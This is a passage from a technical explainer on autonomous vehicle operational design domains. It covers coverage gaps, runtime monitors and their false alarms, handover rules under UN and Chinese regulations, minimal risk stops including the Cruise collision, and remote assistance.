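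Tests and training images from outside the ODD need a label and should not count towards its coverage. Bougacha and colleagues label such runway images "Extended ODD". In the VerticalCAS data, the recorded times until the aircraft passed each other covered a range almost four times as wide as the range in the ODD, and Stefani and colleagues assessed only the data inside the ODD.

Simulated tests can also help locate a limit. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, trained a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, on simulation results for an automated parking system. Their published rules need checking before use, and a solver would immediately find that two of them conflict. Under the same light and visibility, one rule excludes any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another permits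 speeds above 56.64 km/h in light rain.

### Attributes missing from the list

The main objection to all these coverage measures is that they count only the attributes somebody listed, as does the comparison with the training data. If nobody listed the season, a suite run entirely in May can cover every cell and every triple. The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness if the makers' labels do not distinguish a winter street from a summer one.

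Testers can look for signs that an attribute is missing from the list. Wiesbrock proposes dividing cells until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. Suppose the makers run 200 tests in a single cell, 40 of them in winter, and all ten failures occur in winter. This would happen by chance less than once in a million times, so season, or something that changes with it, belongs on the list. The 25% of motorway driving that fitted none of de Gelder's categories was a similar sign. Both checks depend on varied data, so neither would have found a missing attribute in the May suite.

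Another reply is that random samples of real service include unlisted conditions in proportion to how often they occur, so the rule of three covers them too. This is the better answer for common conditions, but it does little for rare ones. If an unlisted condition arises in one encounter in 10,000 and always causes a failure, there is a 74% chance that it will not appear in 3,000 test encounters. The makers would probably discover it only after the shuttle had entered service.

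## Detecting at runtime that the system is outside its domain

The shuttle needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether conditions are still acceptable. A monitor can measure the conditions named in the ODD, for instance with a rain gauge. It can also examine a machine-learning model's inputs or internal state for signs that an image is unlike the training data. Neither check replaces the other, because checking the images would not reveal that the shuttle is speeding and a rain gauge would not reveal a smeared lens.

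Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three groups:

| Monitor | What it examines | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Condition monitor (their "ODD monitor") | Measured conditions, such as position or rainfall | Operation outside the ODD |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | The model's input | Inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data |
| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The model's internal values and output | Inputs that the model gets wrong |

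Condition monitors mostly apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify them by established methods. The other two usually learn what is normal from data. Other researchers use the terms more loosely. Hodge and colleagues, for example, treat recognising an ODD exit as a task for out-of-distribution detection. A reviewer should therefore check what a monitor measures.

### Monitoring a named condition

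The shuttle may drive in up to 10 mm of rain per hour. A common type of rain gauge registers each 0.2 mm of water it collects, which at that rate happens once every 72 seconds, so it would be slow to reveal a sudden cloudburst. Optical sensors respond faster but measure rainfall less directly. In *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*, a study for European road authorities, Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) consider rainfall probably much less useful than visibility. The shuttle's makers set limits on both, so they have to monitor both.

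The monitor next estimates the rainfall and its uncertainty. Suppose the gauge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 mm per hour. A reading of 9.8 mm then leaves about a 21% chance that the true figure is above 10. If the makers accept a chance of at most 5%, the monitor has to report an exit at

10 − 1.645 × 0.25 ≈ 9.6 mm per hour

The shuttle therefore does not operate in some rain that it was designed for. A gauge with half the error would raise the threshold to 9.8 mm and let the shuttle use more of its ODD.

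If five successive readings are 9.5, 9.7, 9.5, 9.7 and 9.4 mm, a monitor with a single threshold at 9.6 mm changes its result four times. Hysteresis prevents this by setting separate thresholds for leaving and returning. The monitor might report an exit at 9.6 mm but a return only after the readings have stayed below 8.5 mm for five minutes. The same five readings then produce one exit and no return. The system loses some operating time, but the alarm is not delayed.

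Delaying the alarm is riskier. Vreeswijk and colleagues want the system to decide at every instant whether it is inside its ODD, but they also argue that a momentary breach should probably not trigger an immediate stop. Writing a duration into the limit satisfies both requirements. If the limit has no duration, a monitor that waits 30 seconds before reporting an exit lets the shuttle drive outside its ODD for that time.

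### Predicting an exit

A vehicle with only a few seconds' warning may be able to do nothing but stop. A warning before departure leaves time to choose another route or delay the trip. The monitor should therefore estimate when a condition will cross its limit. If rainfall is 6 mm per hour and rising by 0.4 mm per hour each minute, it will reach the threshold of 9.6 mm per hour in nine minutes. If the shuttle needs four minutes to reach a safe stopping place, it has to head there by the time rainfall reaches 8 mm per hour.

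A straight-line forecast ignores uncertainty. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting the probability that conditions will be outside the ODD k periods ahead:

Pr(G at time t + k lies outside the ODD | data up to time t)

Here G is the set of monitored conditions. The system issues a standard warning if this probability passes one threshold and a critical warning if it passes a higher one. Suppose the shuttle's forecast for four minutes ahead is 9 mm per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The chance of exceeding 10 mm per hour is about 11%, which would trigger a standard warning set at 10% but not a critical one set at 40%. The proposal also allows a warning when conditions change unexpectedly, since a forecast based on past readings may miss a sudden change.

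DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, cites article L319-3 of the French traffic rules, which requires a system to ask the driver to take over when it anticipates that its conditions of use will probably stop being met. A monitor that reacts only after a limit has been crossed would not satisfy that rule.

### Conditions the vehicle cannot sense

A vehicle may be unable to measure how thick fog is until it has entered it. A roadside weather station can measure the visibility there and send the figure to the vehicle before it arrives. Vreeswijk and colleagues call this arrangement "distributed ODD attribute value awareness". Like advance notice of roadworks, it can turn an unplanned exit from the domain into a planned one. The shuttle's own sensors cannot measure the depth of water in the underpass that floods, so the council could install a water-level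 sensor there and transmit the readings to the shuttle.

The readings have to arrive more often than the condition changes. Vreeswijk and colleagues estimate that visibility can change significantly in about a minute, so a vehicle that relies on outside data needs updates more often than that. Each message should include the time of measurement, because a ten-minute-old report that the underpass is dry won't reflect a cloudburst that began five minutes ago. If the sensor stops transmitting, the monitor should treat the flooding status as unknown and keep the shuttle out of the underpass.

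Few makers can depend on such data yet. Vreeswijk and colleagues expected vehicles to rely entirely on their own sensors in the near term because the roadside infrastructure was not ready, and developers they surveyed agreed. The researchers did not settle who would maintain the data and vouch for their quality, though they favoured a neutral third party. C-Roads, a European programme for connected road services, states that a road operator's guidance on automation does not guarantee safe operation. Makers who use outside data therefore have to show in their own safety case that the data are accurate and timely enough.

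### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Measured conditions can also help predict how well a model will perform. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed them into a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, and calculate the detector's expected performance and the variance of that estimate. This method still misses changes in the image that no listed condition describes. Out-of-distribution detectors look for those changes by scoring each input and rejecting it if the score is too high.

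In the table, x is the image and z is a list of values from inside the model.

| Family | Typical score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 − the highest probability the model gives to any class | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Distance | (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of z in training | Different scenes can produce similar values of z |
| Density | −ln p(z), where p is a distribution fitted to the training data | Rare but harmless inputs also score highly |
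| Reconstruction | ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is a copy made by a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images | The network may also copy simple unfamiliar images well |

The distance score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual a value is relative to the normal variation. If z were a single number with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in training, a value of 160 would be four standard deviations away and score 16. When z contains several numbers, the score also accounts for their covariance, so unusual combinations of individually ordinary values score high too.

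Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Both measures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A detector that easily separates images of streets from photographs of food may still fail to separate images taken through a clean lens from those taken through a slightly greasy one.

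These scores also measure unfamiliarity, whereas a safety engineer mainly wants to know whether the model is wrong. Guérin and colleagues showed that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, partly because a model handles some unfamiliar images correctly. Most detectors of unfamiliar images were designed for models that assign one label to a whole image. Dario and colleagues found very few for object detection, which the shuttle uses to locate each pedestrian in a street.

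### The runway experiments

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on their LARD runway detector, which they trained on 6,410 images. The condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the approach cone, but could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and quantity of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training set. The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the ranges of the model's internal values during correct detections, then rejected values outside those ranges.

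The first test used the original, undegraded test images, which show 79 runways that the model had not seen. The researchers required a close match between the predicted and true outlines of the runway, and counted an image as wrong if it contained a missed or false detection. The results are percentages of all images:

| Monitor | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors missed (residual hazard) | Correct results rejected (availability cost) |
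|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Condition | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The condition and out-of-distribution monitors were each only slightly better than chance, but the out-of-model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Dario and colleagues cite the monitors' nearly additive gains as evidence that they complement each other, but monitors that rejected images at random would also produce nearly additive gains.

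The scoring is somewhat unfair to the condition monitor. The monitor is meant to detect when the aircraft is outside the ODD, but its rejections there count as lost availability whenever the model happens to find the runway. The monitor's 15.9% therefore includes rejections that a safety engineer would want.

A second test used the same images, degraded with noise, blur and other corruptions at three strengths. It gives better evidence that the monitors do different jobs. The condition monitor could not detect the damage. Under the strongest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image and so caught every error. But it rejected 99.8% of images with the mildest noise, although the model was right on 68% of those. Under medium "frosted" blur it caught only 16% of the errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst under the strongest noise, where it caught 6% of the errors.

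Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence, with the out-of-model-scope monitor last, so it judges only images that have passed the other checks. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Why a learned monitor needs its own domain

A learned monitor can fail on unfamiliar inputs just as the model it supervises can, and it has to work in conditions where the model doesn't need to. The shuttle's pedestrian detector needs to work only without snow, but a monitor meant to recognise snow has to work in snow. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) therefore gives an uncertainty estimator, a component that estimates how reliable a model's output is, its own ODD. The estimator's ODD is often wider than the model's, and developers test the estimator throughout it. In the part outside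 the model's ODD, they concentrate on uncertainty caused by a lack of relevant training data.

For the shuttle, this means collecting images of snow, flooded streets and unlit roads that the makers never intend it to drive through. The monitor also has a limited domain. If the makers tested it in snow and fog but not in smoke, they have no evidence that it will recognise smoke. A second monitor to supervise the first would have the same limitation.

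Simple sensors also have domains. Snow can block an unheated rain gauge, which then reads zero in a snowstorm. The shuttle's makers could treat a zero reading as unknown whenever the temperature is near or below freezing, even though their ODD sets no temperature limit.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if exits are rare. Suppose the shuttle's monitor makes one decision every ten seconds, and one of these time windows in 1,000 is outside the ODD. The monitor detects 95% of the windows outside and raises a false alarm in 1% of those inside. In 100,000 windows:

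| | Number of windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 100 | 95 |
| Inside the ODD | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. In general, if a share p of windows is outside, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would hardly help. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare exits are.

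The same arithmetic applies to the runway monitors, which Dario and colleagues tested on images that the model got wrong 20% of the time. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about 20% of the errors and rejected about 8% of the correct results. If the model were wrong on only one image in 1,000 and those rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 400 would flag an actual error.

Adding monitors can make this worse. If the shuttle had a separate monitor for each of its eight attributes, and each independently raised a false alarm in 1% of the windows inside the ODD, at least one would raise a false alarm in 7.7% of those windows. Requiring two alarms in a row can help a great deal. If errors in successive windows were independent, and each exit lasted long enough, about 90% of these alarms would be right. But a wet leaf on the lens is likely to cause a false alarm in the next window too, so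 the makers have to measure how often false alarms repeat.

In a 12-hour day, the original monitor would raise about 43 false alarms and four correct ones. If the shuttle stopped at every alarm, few people would use it, and every needless stop in traffic could cause a collision. Vreeswijk and colleagues report that a vehicle halted in a driving lane is the worst case road authorities imagine. If the alarms went to a human supervisor instead, the supervisor might learn to dismiss them, including the four correct ones. The operator would also be tempted to raise the threshold until the alarms stopped, which would also reduce detection.

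A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. With 999 false alarms for every 95 correct ones, responding reduces harm overall if ignoring a real exit from the domain is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as responding needlessly. Slowing down slightly may easily meet that condition when an emergency stop would not. This is a good reason to have two levels of warning, with a mild response to the first.

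### Narrowing the domain after a fault

A vehicle can also leave its domain because its own abilities have changed. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed narrowing the ODD during operation to a "restricted operational domain" that matches what a damaged vehicle can still do. In one of their examples, recounted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a sensor failure shortens the distance at which a vehicle can detect objects. The vehicle continues in a degraded mode, within tighter limits, and may still complete its trip.

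Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the architecture. It has four parts, which supervise the driving software:

1. Health monitors check the vehicle's components.
2. A manager uses their results to work out the restricted domain.
3. A second monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within it.
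4. A supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose a fault cuts the range of the shuttle's forward sensor to 15 m, while the sensors that cover junctions still work. On a wet road the shuttle needs 21 m to stop from 40 km/h but 13 m from 30 km/h, so the manager lowers the speed limit to 30 km/h. If the shuttle was travelling at 38 km/h, it is outside its restricted domain until it slows down, although nothing in the street has changed.

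Not every fault requires new limits. Mut, of the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of a vehicle that can brake with a force of 3 kN and has an ODD that requires 2 kN. If a fault reduces the force to 2.3 kN, the ODD can stay as it is, but if the fault reduces it to 1.5 kN, the ODD has to shrink.

In his University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell implemented the approach on a research vehicle as a proof of concept. Nolte and colleagues note that the 2018 paper left to future work the important step of feeding the monitoring results into the software that plans the driving. They argue that a vehicle needs both this ability and a separate fallback layer, because replanning can take seconds and some faults require a much faster response.

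The makers still need evidence for each restricted domain, since tests of a healthy shuttle do not show that a damaged one is safe at 30 km/h. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) suggests preparing several ODD definitions in advance, each with a "minimum equipment list" of the subsystems that must be free of faults. These are easier to test than a new domain calculated for every possible fault, but they may make the vehicle stop after a fault it could have handled. Both approaches fail if the health monitors miss the fault.

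### Arguing that the system will detect an exit

A safety case has to connect all these parts. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out an example for automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The main claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Three claims support it:

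- The system correctly determines the values of the ODD's attributes, including road type and snowfall.
- It correctly classifies an ODD exit by comparing those values with the permitted conditions.
- It responds to the exit by carrying out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition.

Each claim can fail separately. A truck might mistake heavy snow for light snow, measure the snow correctly but apply the wrong limit, or recognise that it has left its domain but keep driving. In the example, the general template contains only the first two claims, and the researchers add the third when they adapt the template to the trucks. They acknowledge that such an omission would point to a flaw in the template.

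Loba and colleagues also attach indicators to the claims so that the operator can check the claims in service. For snowfall, the indicator is the false-negative rate, the share of heavy snowfalls that the system fails to detect. If the rate exceeds its threshold, the makers look for the cause. They may find that the threshold rested on a poor assumption and adjust it. Or they may have to change the sensors or narrow the ODD, and then revise the argument.

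Measuring the rate of missed snowfalls requires an independent record of the weather, because a truck that misses a snowfall does not log the miss. A maker that compared the trucks' snowfall readings only with the trucks' own cameras could miss every case in which both failed. Suppose roadside stations record 200 periods of heavy snow on the trucks' routes, and the trucks fail to detect six of them, or 3%. If the true rate were 1%, six or more misses would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the maker would have good reason to investigate.

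The example has no indicator for false alarms. A truck that reported heavy snow all winter would have a false-negative rate of zero but would hardly ever complete a trip. The makers should therefore track both the false-negative and false-alarm rates, and count how often each truck stops needlessly.

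## What the system does on leaving its domain

When a monitor predicts or reports an ODD exit, the system has up to four responses. It can avoid the exit by changing its route or timing, continue with reduced abilities, hand the driving to a human, or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

### Avoiding the exit or driving within tighter limits

Suppose the forecast shows rain reaching the shuttle's limit in nine minutes. If the hospital is six minutes away, the shuttle can finish the trip. If it is twelve minutes away and a shorter mapped route takes eight, the shuttle can switch to that route or wait at the station. A new route can also avoid a flooded underpass, but it is little help against rain that covers the whole town.

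The shuttle can also continue within tighter limits, as in the restricted domains that Colwell and colleagues proposed for damaged vehicles. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, mention a related idea, the "μ-ODD", for infrequent conditions in which a vehicle has more limited capabilities, such as driving slowly in freezing weather. The shuttle's makers might permit 15 km/h in rain of 10 to 12 mm per hour. They would have to test the shuttle in that rain, so they would in effect be extending the ODD to include it at a lower speed limit.

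*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts fallbacks by how much the system can still do afterwards. A fail-operational system switches to backup parts and keeps its full performance. A fail-degraded system continues with restrictions, for instance while it pulls over, and a fail-safe system stops at once. The term "fail-safe" can mislead, because a vehicle that stops at once may stop in the path of a lorry.

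SAE International allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. The safety claim for the ODD doesn't cover that period. If a shuttle needs four minutes to reach a safe stopping place and heavy rain starts after two, it will spend two minutes in conditions its makers excluded from the ODD. The makers therefore need separate evidence that the shuttle can reach a stopping place safely in heavy rain, even though it isn't allowed to carry passengers routinely in those conditions.

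### Who must act at Level 3 and at Level 4

At Level 3, where a human provides the fallback, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover, and the human then either drives on or stops the car. In one of SAE International's examples, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene and requests a takeover, and the driver steers around the crash without stopping.

Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when the shoulder is clear, but they aren't Level 4 because they can't do it in every case. If a Level 3 driver never responds, the vehicle may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its path. J3016 treats this strategy as a function of the vehicle, separate from the automated driving system.

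A Level 4 system may let a willing occupant take over the driving, but its makers can forbid this, since a hurried takeover may be riskier than an automated stop. The shuttle has no driver, so it must always be able to stop by itself.

### Handover under UN Regulation No. 157

The law can require more of a Level 3 car than J3016 does. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157*, in the version that took effect in January 2023, requires a lane-keeping system to stop the car if the driver does not take over. The sequence is:

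1. The system issues a "transition demand", a warning that asks the driver to take over. It continues to drive and may slow down.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning and adds a physical signal, such as vibration.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

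After a severe fault, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 36.1 m per second. If it holds that speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers:

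36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 m

The stop takes about 19 seconds. At 95 km/h, the limit for Drive Pilot, the distance is about 351 m.

A car whose sensors reach only 250 m therefore can't rely on them for a planned exit at 130 km/h and needs a map or a message from the road operator. If it detects an unexpected obstruction at 250 m, it can stop within 163 m, so it can wait only 2.4 seconds before braking. The driver therefore has the full ten seconds to respond only when the system has information about the limit well in advance or can safely continue in the meantime.

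### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments. Across 520 conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45. The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and after practice, and more slowly if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers.

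Those averages hide the slowest people, for whom the ten seconds matter most. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over on a motorway when nothing urgent was happening:

| Before the request | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the drive | 4.56 s | 1.97–25.75 s |
| Reading | 6.06 s | 3.17–20.99 s |

The slowest drivers may have been able to respond faster, since they had no reason to hurry. But if a driver took 21 seconds to take over at 130 km/h, a car following the UN rule would already have stopped on the motorway.

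A driver who has taken hold of the controls may not yet be driving well. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that people given five seconds' warning acted sooner than those given seven, but made worse decisions. If a maker reports only the average time until drivers grasp the wheel, readers learn little about whether handovers are safe. The experiments mostly tested alert volunteers, so they don't show how someone who has dozed off would respond.

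### Choosing where to stop

The phrase "minimal risk condition" suggests safety, but the stop need only be the least risky option available. Kröger and Brettin emphasise that this may still be an unacceptable risk. The options differ in what the vehicle must still be able to do:

| Place | What the vehicle needs | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Current lane | Braking and enough steering to stay in the lane | A collision from behind, or a blocked ambulance |
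| Shoulder or roadside | A view of the adjacent lanes and the ability to cross them | A collision while moving over, or passing traffic hitting people who get out |
| Car park or depot | Several more minutes of driving | A second fault, or longer driving outside the ODD |

Whether the lane or the shoulder is the safer place to stop depends on how long the vehicle will be there. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving onto the shoulder adds 30 units of risk, and that standing there adds 1 unit per minute, while standing in the lane adds 10. For a stop of t minutes, the total is 10t in the lane and 30 + t on the shoulder. The lane is safer for stops shorter than 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the shoulder is safer for longer ones. The vehicle can seldom predict how long help will take, so its makers have to choose a rule using estimates from their service.

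Braking too hard can cause the collision that the stop is meant to prevent. The shuttle's makers have limited it to 40 km/h, but if a faster version were travelling at 50 km/h, a car following one second behind at the same speed would be 14 m away. Assume the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the shuttle also brakes at 8 m/s², the car would need a gap of 21 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the shuttle. If the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s², the car stops about 5 m behind it.

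*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* recounts earlier simulations of this kind of stop for a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road. The simulations varied the braking and the following vehicle's reaction time, and the researchers concluded that braking in a straight line could be unsafe. The 2026 paper argues that a manoeuvre that ignores the vehicle's surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end in a minimal risk condition.

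### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

In its recall report the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The system was designed to clear the lane after many kinds of crash, so the car moved to do so with the woman under it. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had a view of her legs. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. The car stopped for the second time only because its software registered a wheel's unusual motion as a fault.

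In this case the car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane. Before moving again, it needed to check that nobody was underneath or beside it, and a car may be unable to do that after a collision that damages or covers its sensors. A rule that ranks stopping places by their distance from traffic therefore needs an exception for any suspected contact with a person.

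California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

### What the new UN and Chinese rules require

UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, uses the term "mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because a stop can reduce risk without minimizing it. The regulation sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. Proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for a full stop with the parking brake applied and possibly the hazard lights on. The vehicle could stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space.

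The UN rules divide features into ADSF-1, which needs a user who can take over, and ADSF-2, which does not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must reach a mitigated risk condition if nobody responds. In April 2026, SAE proposed correcting draft guidance that had suggested a lower standard for ADSF-2. Under its wording, both types would have to aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD.

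Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want more explicit handover rules that would address the difference between a driver who has touched the wheel and one who is ready to drive. The UN has not adopted their October 2026 proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. If the user was not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the system would have to cancel the handover and stop the vehicle. If there was too little time for a handover, it would have to begin the fallback without attempting one. The system would also release control gradually and could take it back if the vehicle became unstable.

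SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, notes that the text requires manufacturers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it completes a stop in an unsafe place or has a conflict on the way there. The text also does not define an unsafe place. A car that narrowly missed a cyclist while pulling over could therefore count as a successful fallback. Manufacturers should record such cases anyway, because they can reveal a dangerous stopping rule before it injures someone.

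China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where a vehicle must stop. China published it on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 vehicle whose driver fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can still intervene during the manoeuvre, but must restart the vehicle before reactivating the automation. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

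This order gives an authority something definite to test, whereas the UN text mostly leaves the matter to the manufacturer's safety case. But there are reasons to stay in the lane besides the severity of a failure. The Cruise car was able to make its second movement because it could still drive.

### Remote help and the December 2025 power cut

A vehicle that can't continue alone may send a request for help to a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person supplies information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, while the automated system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a data link.

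Many vehicles can need human help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic signals across much of the city. Driverless Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe to proceed, and the surge of requests delayed the replies.

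Delays in answering requests can build up quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so the team can answer 40 per minute. They can easily handle the usual 5 per minute. If 60 per minute arrive, the queue grows by 20 each minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes. Makers who size the remote team by the average number of requests assume that vehicles get into difficulty independently, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can affect many vehicles at once.

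The European Commission has since proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain has suggested considering requirements for when expected remote support does not arrive. GlobalAutoRegs lists both proposals among the October 2026 papers.

A further problem is that the data link can fail while a vehicle is using remote help outside its ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a vehicle that reaches a construction site its automated system cannot handle. A remote operator is guiding it through when the connection fails, which leaves the automated system in conditions it was not designed for. J3016 calls for a fallback when a vehicle leaves its ODD, but this vehicle had already left before the connection failed, so the failure does not cause a new exit. Unless the makers have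 planned for this case, nobody knows what the vehicle will do.

The paper's solution is to give remote operation its own ODD, limited to places and conditions in which an on-board system can complete an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre. That system may be the automated driving system or a separate one built only for stopping. The makers then have to prove that the vehicle can stop acceptably whenever the connection fails, rather than that the connection will never fail, which is almost impossible to prove.

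Suppose a remote operator wants to guide the shuttle past the Saturday market. If the shuttle takes one second to detect a lost connection and start braking, and then slows at 4 m/s², it will travel 3.7 m before stopping from 10 km/h, and 17 m from 30 km/h. If its own sensors can check only the next 5 m between the stalls, 10 km/h may be acceptable but 30 km/h is not. If they cannot recognise a person stepping out from a stall, the operator should not take the shuttle through at either speed.

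A drawback of this approach is that the stopping system must work in conditions that the automated driving system could not handle, although its task is easier. Some construction sites will be too confusing even for the stopping system, and a person will have to go to the vehicle.

### Leaving a minimal risk condition

A stopped vehicle eventually has to move, and the right next step depends on why it stopped. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre in private cars, including flash ice, a lost radio link, a failed power supply and passengers who interfere with the driving. A car that stopped for fog can resume when the fog clears, but one that has lost its backup power supply may be able to drive but have no protection against a second fault.

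The rules give little guidance on such partial failures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to take part. Germany lets a remote supervisor approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or suggest another. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move the vehicle if it cannot move off by itself.

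The remote operator has to understand the situation inside and outside the car, decide whether the fault is really gone and find a way back into traffic, perhaps after hours with nothing to do. One operator may be responsible for several cars, and the fault that stopped a car may also have disabled its cameras. Kröger and Brettin think errors are rather likely, though experience may reduce them. Better self-checks could take over some of this work, but Kröger and Brettin expect outside help to remain indispensable at least while such cars are being introduced.

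They also cite earlier research that judges these stops by how often they happen, how dangerous the position is and how easily someone can resolve them. All three matter to the council. A shuttle that stops in a quiet lay-by five times a day is a nuisance, and a stop on a level crossing is intolerable even if it is rare and help arrives within ten minutes.

### Which parts must survive a fault

A fallback works only if the parts it needs still work. Amendments to the UN's parallel global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require manufacturers to describe how a feature responds to failures, whether by using a fallback, redundant parts or different kinds of system, or by removing a function.

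*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* offers a way to decide which parts need a backup. For each condition in the ODD and each possible fault, engineers choose whether the vehicle must keep its full performance, continue in a degraded mode or only stop. That choice determines which abilities must remain and how strong each must be. The method combines overlapping sensors by the formula

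combined ability = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

where each q is one sensor's contribution, from 0 to 1, in the given condition. The paper uses this as an engineering score, not as a probability.

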